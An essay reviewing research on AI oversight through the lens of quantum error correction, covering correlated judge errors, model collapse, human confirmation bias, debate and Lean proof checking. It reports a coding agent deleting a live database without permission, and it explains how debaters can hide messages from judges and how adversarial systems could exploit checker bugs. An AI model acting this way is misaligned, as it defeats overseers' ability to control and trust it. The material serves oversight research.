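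Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models shared far fewer errors with weaker models than with each other. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes on the first set of questions, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the panel's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone achieved 93.3%. Using a mix of strong and weak judges for oversight also conflicts with Christiano's requirement that the agents have similar abilities.

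*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. If that trend continues, the votes will become less independent in later rounds of recursive oversight, when humans depend on them most.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so voting failed to select some of the right answers that were available.

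### Checking proposals instead of counting answers

Christiano's agents approve or reject proposals, so they don't all have to come up with the same answer. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a simpler system of this kind in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model, the generator, proposes a response, and several copies of a similar model check it separately. If too few approve, the generator tries again.

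Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks that the generator often failed. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the generator gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. In the second, a user tried to trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing a password, and succeeded 22% of the time. With six checkers, four of which had to approve, the failure rates fell to 15.6% and 3.2%. (The formula and approval rates they give match these results only if three approvals were enough, so their runs may have required only three.) For the mathematics problem, each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked one.

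The checkers made many mistakes. In the mathematics task, they approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. The system still worked because a wrong answer rarely got several approvals by chance. Watts and Sokol prove that with suitable numbers of checkers and approvals, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion could cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the first task, and 160 times as much in the second.

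The proof requires the response that checkers approve most often to be safe. Watts and Sokol found this to be true among the 100 responses they sampled for the first task and the 50 for the second, but samples that small can't rule out a rare, harmful response that nearly every checker would approve. If such a response exists, adding checkers and requiring more approvals eventually makes it more likely to be the one accepted, because the stricter test rejects safe responses more often than the harmful one. The generator in these experiments had no incentive to look for such a response, but the adversary in Christiano's scheme would.

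## What could serve as the fresh supply in AI oversight?

A majority vote among copies of a model can't remove the errors they share, just as a noisy quantum computer can't remove its own disorder without fresh ancillas. In recursive oversight, the equivalent would be new information in each round that is free of the errors of the AI systems under review. Research on oversight doesn't describe such information as ancillas, but the conditions that ancillas must meet are a useful test for it.

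Ancillas must have few faults, those faults must not share a cause, and enough fresh ancillas must keep arriving. Oversight similarly needs a source that people can renew, that provides enough checks for the amount of work the AI does, and whose errors don't come from the system under review. The main candidates are data that can be shown to come from people, new human judgement, and outcomes in the world, such as the results of running an experiment or a program.

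### When does information have to come from outside?

An AI system's own record of its work is sometimes enough to judge that work. For example, anyone can check whether a list is in alphabetical order by reading it. Li and colleagues ask when the record is not enough. In their model, people give the system a goal, and drift occurs when the system pursues a different one. A monitor reads the system's entire record and must decide whether drift has occurred.

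Suppose a coding agent must update service A, which it can reach only through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. In one run the alias leads to A. In another it leads to service B, but the agent receives the same responses. The two runs leave identical records, so a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. This is Li and colleagues' Proposition 1. More monitors don't help if they all read the same record. Authenticated information about which service the alias leads to does help, and Li and colleagues call the point where such information enters the system an anchor.

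References in scientific papers present the same problem. An entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether or not the work exists, so a reader has to look it up to find out. According to an audit that Li and colleagues cite, about one in 277 biomedical papers published early in 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

The proposition follows almost immediately from its premise, so its importance depends on how often two such runs can occur, which Li and colleagues say designers have to establish for each deployment. Where the record settles the question, people can check the specification in advance and may need almost no outside information during the run.

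Where outside information is necessary, the next question is how often. Li and colleagues divide a task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. If each unit is right with probability at least p, given that all earlier ones were right, then L units in a row are all right with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target τ, the checks can be at most

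L* = ln τ / ln p

units apart, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives 13.5, so the checks can be at most 13 units apart. The chance that all 13 units are right is then at least 51%, whereas for 14 units the guarantee would be only 49%. A target of 0.5 is lenient, since almost half of the stretches between checks could contain an error. Raising it to 0.9 reduces the distance to two units.

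The checks therefore have to be good at finding and repairing errors. If each one repairs a faulty stretch at least 99% of the time and never spoils a sound one, the chance that any of the eight checks in a 100-unit task fails is at most 3.8%. For a single check at the end, the limit is only 1%, but Li and colleagues warn against ranking the two schedules by these limits. The 3.8% limit counts any failed check, even if a later one corrects the error. The model also gives the final check the same 99% chance of repairing an error, although in practice an error followed by dozens of later steps would probably be harder to fix.

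With this arrangement, a longer task of 10,000 units needs 770 checks, and the upper limit on the risk of failure rises to 98%. If each point instead had two independent checks, either of which could repair an error that the other missed, both would fail only once in 10,000 times, and the limit for the whole task would fall back to 3.7%. Two checks that tended to miss the same errors would not give this improvement. With this extension, which is not in Li and colleagues' paper, the number of checks at each point needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length, as the number of fresh qubits in a quantum memory does.

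### Does training need fresh data?

The most thorough research on what happens when outside information runs out concerns model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on a set of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Each later model then learned from a dataset of the same size generated by the model before it.

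Shumailov and colleagues found that the models got worse over the generations when none of the original text remained in the training data, though they still learned part of the task. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in every generation. Li and colleagues point out that the runs with original text also trained for ten passes through the data in each generation instead of five, so the retained text may not fully explain the smaller decline.

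Part of the explanation is that a finite sample can miss rare cases. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. The next model then never learns the fact and can't pass it on. In the simplest mathematical version, where models copy the frequencies in their data perfectly, repeated sampling eventually leaves only one outcome.

Model collapse makes a model's output more uniform, and fresh data restore the variety, whereas in a noisy computer fresh parts remove disorder. In both cases, the system loses information about its original state and cannot recover it on its own.

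*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) compared several ways of training models on their predecessors' output and concluded that quality or diversity declines unless each generation gets enough fresh real data. If this were true of all such training, fresh data would be as necessary to it as ancillas are to a quantum computer.

However, the early studies mostly assumed that each generation's data replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the old data and adding the new. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose with every generation when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the old stories were kept as well.

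They also analysed a sequence of linear models, each fitted to the output of earlier ones, where the difference is easy to calculate. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If all the data accumulate, round i adds at most about 1/i² as much error as the first round, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. The table applies their formulas to 100 rounds.

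| What each new model learns from | Error added in round i, compared with round 1 | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, always the same amount | 1 | 100 |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | About 1/i | About 5 |
| The original data and all output since | At most about 1/i² | At most about 1.6 |

More generated data slow the growth in error, as the second row shows, but only the original data stop it. No new real data enter in the third row. Every model trains again on the original set, which serves as a fixed reference rather than a fresh supply. Successive models can train on the same text, but a quantum computer must reset an ancilla before reusing it.

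Keeping the original data doesn't always prevent models from getting worse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) let real and generated data accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance then declined gradually, presumably because the original data made up a shrinking share of each sample. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a later proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

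In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that in their regression models, even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from reducing the error any further. The remaining error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so with a great deal of data, 1% of synthetic data leaves only one ten-thousandth of the error that training on synthetic data alone would leave. This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it goes to zero as the data grow. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions of model collapse vary and adopts another, which compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

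None of these experiments tested oversight directly. They measured how well models reproduced the original data, whatever those data were. The stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as real data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No judge approved or rejected the output, and no model had an incentive to get errors past one. Above all, recursive oversight is meant to produce systems that can do more than the people who supplied the first data. Old human writing can keep a model from drifting away from what people have written, but it doesn't contain answers to questions that people haven't yet been able to answer.

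### A sealed set of answers

Human-made data would be more useful for checking models if the models had never learned from them, but such data are getting harder to find. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes an internet already full of synthetic material that nobody can tell apart from real material. Readers often can't tell from the text alone who wrote it, since a person and a model can write the same sentence. This is another case of Proposition 1, and the missing information is a trustworthy record of where the text came from. A date before language models existed would be enough, but no new text can come from that period.

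A developer could instead pay people to answer new questions without AI help, and lock the answers away. In each round of oversight, the developer would open some of these answers and compare them with the models' answers. The sealed answers would be like the ancillas that a quantum computer can store under dephasing noise, which stay clean until they are used. With 10,000 sealed answers and 500 opened per round, the stock would last 20 rounds.

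The answers run out because using them makes them less independent. If they enter the training data, a model can learn them. Even if they don't, the developer may choose which model to keep by its score on them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, each of which would be right 90% of the time on new questions, and checks them all against the same 400 answers. The best version will probably score between 94% and 95% by luck alone, and the developer would need fresh questions to discover this.

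A quantum computer can reset a used ancilla, but nobody can make a developer forget a test result, so the only dependable way to renew the set is to write new questions. Sealed answers can also become outdated, because facts change and people revise their standards. And if models are meant to take on harder work in each round, a set prepared for the first round may be a poor test for the tenth.

The number of answers required depends on how reliable the system is supposed to be. The spacing formula allows 13 units between checks if p is 0.95, but 692 if p is 0.999. More capable systems could therefore need far fewer checks per unit of work, as Li and colleagues expect. But someone first has to establish p by comparing the system's work with a trusted standard. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.95, an evaluator would need to see 59 independent units without an error, and for 0.999,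 about 3,000. As systems become more reliable, much of the need for outside information therefore shifts from the run to the tests before it.

### Can people remain an independent source?

Human judgement seems easier to renew than a sealed set, since people can consider each new piece of work. It might even replace fresh data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) finds that, under suitable conditions, a model can improve by learning from its own predictions without additional real data if something outside the model checks them. But the training data then reflect the judge's limits. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* examines judges who have seen only a narrow range of real examples. They select synthetic data that fit what they know, and over many rounds this reduces the diversity of the data instead of protecting it.

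A more immediate danger in oversight is that judges form their opinions with help from the system they are judging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people can check an AI model they know is right most of the time. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model answered three of the four correctly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer.

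Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on questions where the model's answer was wrong. Some participants caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that could keep a false story consistent.

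The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the facts. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were not allowed to use other AI systems. They saw GPT-4's answer first, and half of them also received its suggestions for what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

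The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues offered the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the effect. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The participants had outside sources in front of them, but the model's answer influenced what they found convincing.

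Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%.

For oversight, the averages may matter less than whether people make the same mistakes as the model. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was only about as accurate as its best member, because the judges shared so many errors. If people all accepted the same AI answer, a vote among them would add nothing. Recchia and colleagues didn't measure how much their participants' errors overlapped, and people would share some errors anyway because some questions are hard for everyone. But AI help could make each judge slightly more accurate and still make the panel much less useful. Judges who get their facts from the model under review can't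 independently check those facts.

Broader evidence also suggests that adding a person does not always improve results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Li and colleagues report that the combinations did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Recchia and colleagues add, from the same analysis, that combinations tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, which is the situation recursive oversight is supposed to handle. Combinations also lost on decisions but gained on creating content. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and those from the last two years of that period showed no overall effect.

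A human check could still be useful despite these averages, especially if the person only flags problems and doesn't overrule the AI's answer. A person who is right less often than the AI can still notice errors that it misses. But people also turn right answers into wrong ones, and Li and colleagues' calculation assumes that checks never do this. If each check spoiled just 1% of sound stretches, the limit on the risk for the 100-unit task would rise from 3.8% to 7.7%.

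Judges can also lose their independence without hearing anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater has plenty of true evidence that it is, and presents the evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety, but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which nobody had asked about.

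Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate with no human participants. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. The debater can convey a hidden message by shifting every report slightly up or down. In the simplest case, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affect its chance of winning. The amount the transcript reveals about the message grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the transcript has revealed all of it. With shifts of 0.04 points, revealing the whole message takes on the order of six million steps. Tiny errors in the same direction add up here, as do the systematic errors that Preskill worried about in quantum computers.

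One proposal is to let the opponent also challenge the average error over many steps. Averaging over 100 times as many steps reveals a bias one tenth as large, but gives the judge more to check. Such challenges limit one way of passing hidden messages, but debaters can still choose which true things to mention.

In Holland and colleagues' model, an outside source called an oracle settles disputed steps. The oracle may represent human judgement, search results or sensor readings. Its answers are independent of one another, even when the question is the same, so it is in effect an ideal fresh supply. A human judge, by contrast, remembers earlier debates and brings the evidence selected for all of them to the next one. Judges can't be reset like ancillas, but an overseer could regularly replace them with new ones, and keep some of the new judges away from AI advice on the subject until they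 have given their opinion. This would reduce the number of judgements available, and it would become harder as more people relied on AI in their ordinary work.

### Letting the world answer

People judge AI advice much better when they find out afterwards whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions in turn with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without this feedback, participants did not learn which assistants to trust, and the unreliable ones persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable ones.

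The questions had known answers, which the experimenters could supply immediately. In real oversight, that feedback would have to come from somewhere, and the most independent source is often what happens when people act on the AI's work. A persuasive argument for a faulty program won't make the program run correctly. Outcomes also renew themselves, since every new run or experiment can produce new evidence. (A program that checks mathematical proofs is a different kind of help, because it applies the same fixed rules every time.)

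Executed code comes closest to meeting all the conditions for a fresh supply. A developer can run thousands of tests on every version of a program, and the results don't depend on anybody's opinion of it. But someone has to choose the tests, and that choice may not be independent of the AI. If the AI that wrote the program also wrote the tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass anyway. In the example of the misleading alias, the agent could run every available test and get the expected result each time, because it would be testing the wrong service.

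Good results in one setting are also weak evidence of good results in others. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents learned to navigate an environment that was then changed. The agents still navigated skilfully, but towards things that had only coincided with the reward during training. More tests in the original environment would not have revealed this, because the intended goal and the learned one led to the same behaviour there.

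An AI system can also influence which outcomes people see. Suppose a bank uses a model to reject loan applicants who it predicts won't repay. The bank learns which accepted applicants fail to repay, but not whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Later models trained on these records will lack the same information. To get it independently of the model's decisions, the bank would have to lend to some applicants the model would reject, and accept some losses.

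Other outcomes arrive too late to be useful as a check. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on changes. The deletion was clear evidence of an error, but by then the damage was done. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a check before every serious irreversible action, even if the last check was recent. That check has to rely on simulations, small trials or human judgement.

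Slow outcomes limit the supply in much the same way. A software test may take seconds, while a medical trial can take years. If an AI system designs a city's transit network, the city learns how well the design works only after building it, and never learns how the rejected designs would have performed. Overseers can use quick outcomes to find out which judges and models deserve trust on similar questions, but the decisions they most need help with may have the fewest outcomes to learn from.

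## What could serve as the error-free control in AI oversight?

New information about an AI system's work is useful only if the oversight process handles it correctly. Some part of the process has to divide each task into subtasks, send them to people or models, pass on the answers and count the votes. A training procedure has to turn the approved answers into the next model. A checker, which may be a person, a model or an ordinary program, has to accept or reject the result. Designers of oversight processes usually assume that most of these parts work as intended, much as designers of quantum computers assume that the classical controller does, though research on oversight doesn't make this comparison.

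### A million steps without an error

Ordinary software can do some of these jobs almost perfectly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER around such software and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Working alone, leading models of 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with more.

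MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a language model. The model sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system asks for the same move several times, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, for example, an answer can win by 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

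1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose one vote in 1,000 is wrong. If a single vote decided each move, the system would have almost no chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one move in a million, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and gives a 99.9% chance. A task 1,000 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

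The system has to vote after every move. If each call covered 1,000 moves, and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The system would have to collect a huge number of answers to get two correct ones that matched.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The model completed the puzzle without a wrong move. The first three votes settled the great majority of moves, but one move took 18 rounds, far more than the formula would predict if all moves were equally hard. If the model had preferred a particular wrong answer on just one move, extra votes would have made that answer more likely to win, and the run would have failed.

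MAKER tries to reduce shared errors by discarding any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded these answers.

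### What the models didn't have to do

People and ordinary code did several jobs in this experiment that would be harder in a less regular task.

| Job | What did it in the experiment | The difficulty in a less regular task |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the task into steps | People decided in advance that each move was one step | Nobody may know how to divide the task into steps that models can do reliably |
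| Choose a strategy | People put it in every prompt | A model may have to find one |
| Pass on the state of the task | Code copied the winning position into the next prompt | A summary of a long project can leave out something important |
| Screen the answers | Code checked their length and format | A wrong answer can be short and tidy |
| Count the votes | Code counted exact matches | Two answers can mean the same thing in different words |
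| Decide how large a lead to require | The team measured error rates on moves with known answers | There may be no known answers |

The code had to be extremely reliable. If it had randomly passed along a wrong position once in a million moves on average, the run would have had only about a 35% chance of success, even if every vote had been correct. Modern chips fail far less often than that. Bugs in the program are a greater concern, because every computer that runs it repeats them whenever the same situation comes up.

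Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan rather than make one, and they acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. In early experiments with a more general system, models also proposed ways to divide up a task and voted on the proposals. The researchers report promising results on multiplying long numbers. But this approach gives models some of the jobs that people and reliable code did before, so voting has to guard against errors in the plan as well as in the individual steps.

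Reliable software is least helpful in training. A computer can update a model's weights exactly as programmed, and the model may still behave in ways nobody intended. MAKER avoided this problem by using the same model throughout, but recursive oversight can't, since it trains a new model each round.

### Small programs that check large proofs

The best candidates for an error-free checker come from mathematics. A proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check if every step is written out. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, has a relatively small component called the kernel that checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The rest of the process can be unreliable, because a mistake in it normally leads to a proof that the kernel rejects. One valid proof is enough even if a thousand other attempts failed, so the process doesn't need a majority. In fault-tolerance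 terms, the kernel is a fixed reference, because it has to stay correct however many proofs it checks.

Anthropic reports that dozens of AI agents running its model Claude used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If one in 1,000 of those theorems had contained an undetected error, about 30 would have been wrong, and any one of them could have invalidated the whole proof.

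According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally told the agents what to work on next. The agents usually checked the wording of one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false statements this way.

Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The work succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. The platform recorded which theorems depended on which others, and the agents used this record to decide what to prove next. A mistake in the record could have wasted a lot of work, but it couldn't have made a false theorem pass the kernel's final check. MAKER had no such final check, so a mistake in its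 code could have spoiled the result. A reliable checker can therefore reduce the amount of other software that people have to trust.

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project by the company. It concerns groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and mathematicians had needed about 15,000 pages to classify them. In 24 days, dozens of agents working under Axiom's staff turned this proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that they found a flaw in a published argument during the work and proved the result another way.

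### What exactly did the computer check?

The kernel guarantees that a statement follows from the definitions and axioms its proof uses. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, this doesn't show that the statement is the one people meant. Suppose a bank wants software that never lets customers overdraw their accounts, and a programmer writes this condition as "the balance after a withdrawal is at least zero". If the program stores balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the condition is always true, because Lean's subtraction for these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The kernel would correctly accept a proof, and the software could still let customers overdraw.

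The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it needs little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups takes more care. It says every such group is cyclic of prime order, alternating, of Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions, so a reader also has to check that the formal definitions of these groups are the usual ones.

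Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone first writes the theorem, without a proof, in a file that the untrusted party can't change. The untrusted party submits a second file with the theorem and a proof. Comparator checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. The person who wrote the first file must have stated the theorem correctly, but doesn't have to read the proof.

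### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel can have bugs. The most serious kind, called a soundness bug, lets it accept a proof of a false statement. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a single contradiction. Carneiro (2025) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Developers introduced some when they extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster. Carneiro found another while working to verify a second checker.

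In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and comparator was not vulnerable. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes the second, which was more serious because an attacker could exploit it even when the user checked the proof with comparator.

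This second bug came to light through Ramana Kumar's false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explain that the official kernel never inspected the invalid part of the proof, and that the old version of nanoda inspected it but accepted it. They produced a fix within an hour of the report.

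The developers concluded that checking with a second kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both. A second kernel protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to exploit two bugs at once, but less well against an AI system that searches for flaws in every checker it has to pass. Separate kernels can also share flaws. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the official design.

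Lean now also comes with two formally verified kernels, whose code has been proved to meet a precise specification. Even if several kernels agree, users still have to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels, and that comparator works. They must also trust the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop untrusted code from interfering with the check.

The trusted part can also grow without anyone intending it to. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that received Lean's usual mark of approval, a pair of blue ticks. Lean lets users speed up a proof by running a calculation as compiled code and trusting the answer, which adds the entire compiler to what the proof's readers must trust. For one function, which extracts part of a piece of text, the compiled code gave a different answer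 from Lean's logical definition. Combining the two answers produced a contradiction, from which the theorem followed. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one for the compiled calculation.

### Facts from a model, verdicts from a solver

Most of what overseers want to know about an AI system isn't a mathematical theorem. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to use formal checking anyway by dividing the work between a language model and a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions hold. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must begin on the day of arrival.

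1. A language model turns the request into separate conditions, one about the budget and one about the dates.
2. Ordinary code reads prices and dates directly from the agent's record where they are in a fixed format, and a language model extracts the other facts. The trip costs $750. The flight arrives on 16 March, but the hotel booking starts on 15 March.
3. The system writes the conditions and facts in Dafny, a language for programs that a computer can verify.
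4. The solver finds that the trip meets the budget but breaks the rule about dates, and the system rejects it.

A language model that judged the whole record at once might overlook the one-day difference, but the solver never does. The agent also can't influence the solver with a persuasive explanation, because the solver receives only the extracted facts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the behaviour of seven AI models and compared it with a language model that judged the records directly. They reported an average accuracy gain of 16.6%, but the gain varied greatly by task, averaging about 28 percentage points for detecting deception, 16 for detecting unsafe behaviour and 9 for checking users' requirements. A judge with 7 billion weights detected deception by a 72-billion-weight model more than 90% of the time. The solver's findings also helped agents correct their own work. After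 three rounds of feedback, Claude Opus 4.5's score on a safety test rose from 70.7% to 99.8%.

The "right" verdict in these tests was the majority vote of three leading language models, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. If the three models shared errors, as the panels in earlier experiments did, the tests would have counted some wrong verdicts as right.

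Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language models, which still turn the request into conditions and extract the facts. Even the Paris example contains an error in turning the request into conditions. The user wanted the hotel stay to begin on the day of arrival, but the formal condition requires only that it not begin earlier. A booking from 20 March would therefore pass, though it would leave the traveller without a room for four nights.

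Errors in extracting facts also add up when a verdict depends on many facts, and the solver can't detect a wrong one. It couldn't help in the case of the coding agent with the misleading alias either, because the agent's record lacks the necessary information.

### A checker that may be perfect

A simple checker can be very valuable even if we can't be certain that it is free of errors. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) worked out how much such a checker can add to a more complicated system known to fail occasionally. One of them had helped assess the safety of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems, each able to shut the reactor down on its own. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the safety case required it to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed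 to shut down. The second is much simpler and uses fixed wiring instead of software.

Experiments have shown that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they fail together. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, both would fail together once in a million cases only if their failures were independent. Suppose instead that 1% of cases are difficult, and that each system fails on a random 10% of those and on no others. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but both fail together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

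Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask a different question about the simple system. Instead of estimating how often it fails, they estimate the probability that it has any flaw that could ever cause a failure. If it has none, the two systems can't fail together. If it has one, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main system does. This gives

chance that both fail ≤ a × b,

where a is the chance that the main system fails in a randomly chosen case, and b is the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If both are one in 1,000, the result is one in a million. Multiplying is valid here because the simple system is either perfect or not, whichever case comes up next. A difficult case may make the main system more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a flaw into the simple one.

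The calculation has several conditions:

- Either system must be able to make the situation safe without the other.
- Little machinery may connect the two, because a fault in that machinery could disable both.
- The engineers must have stated correctly what counts as a dangerous failure. A checker that perfectly enforces the wrong condition is no help.
- The estimates of a and b must not be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood the task in a way that makes both numbers 10%, and that otherwise both are zero. Each number is then one in 1,000 on average, but the average of their product is one in 10,000.

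There is also a cost, because a second system that can trigger a shutdown may cause more unnecessary ones.

Littlewood and Rushby don't discuss AI, but their calculation could apply to a panel of AI judges backed by a simple program that can block an action. The panel would be the main system, with a measurable failure rate a, and the program would be the part that might be perfect, with a probability b that it isn't. But a applies only to randomly chosen cases. An AI system that looked for cases its judges got wrong could make them fail nearly every time. The upper limit on the risk would then be b alone, or one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Even that figure would be hard to justify for a program as complex as Lean's kernel. Every version with the July bugs was imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, although proofs written in good faith would hardly ever have triggered them.

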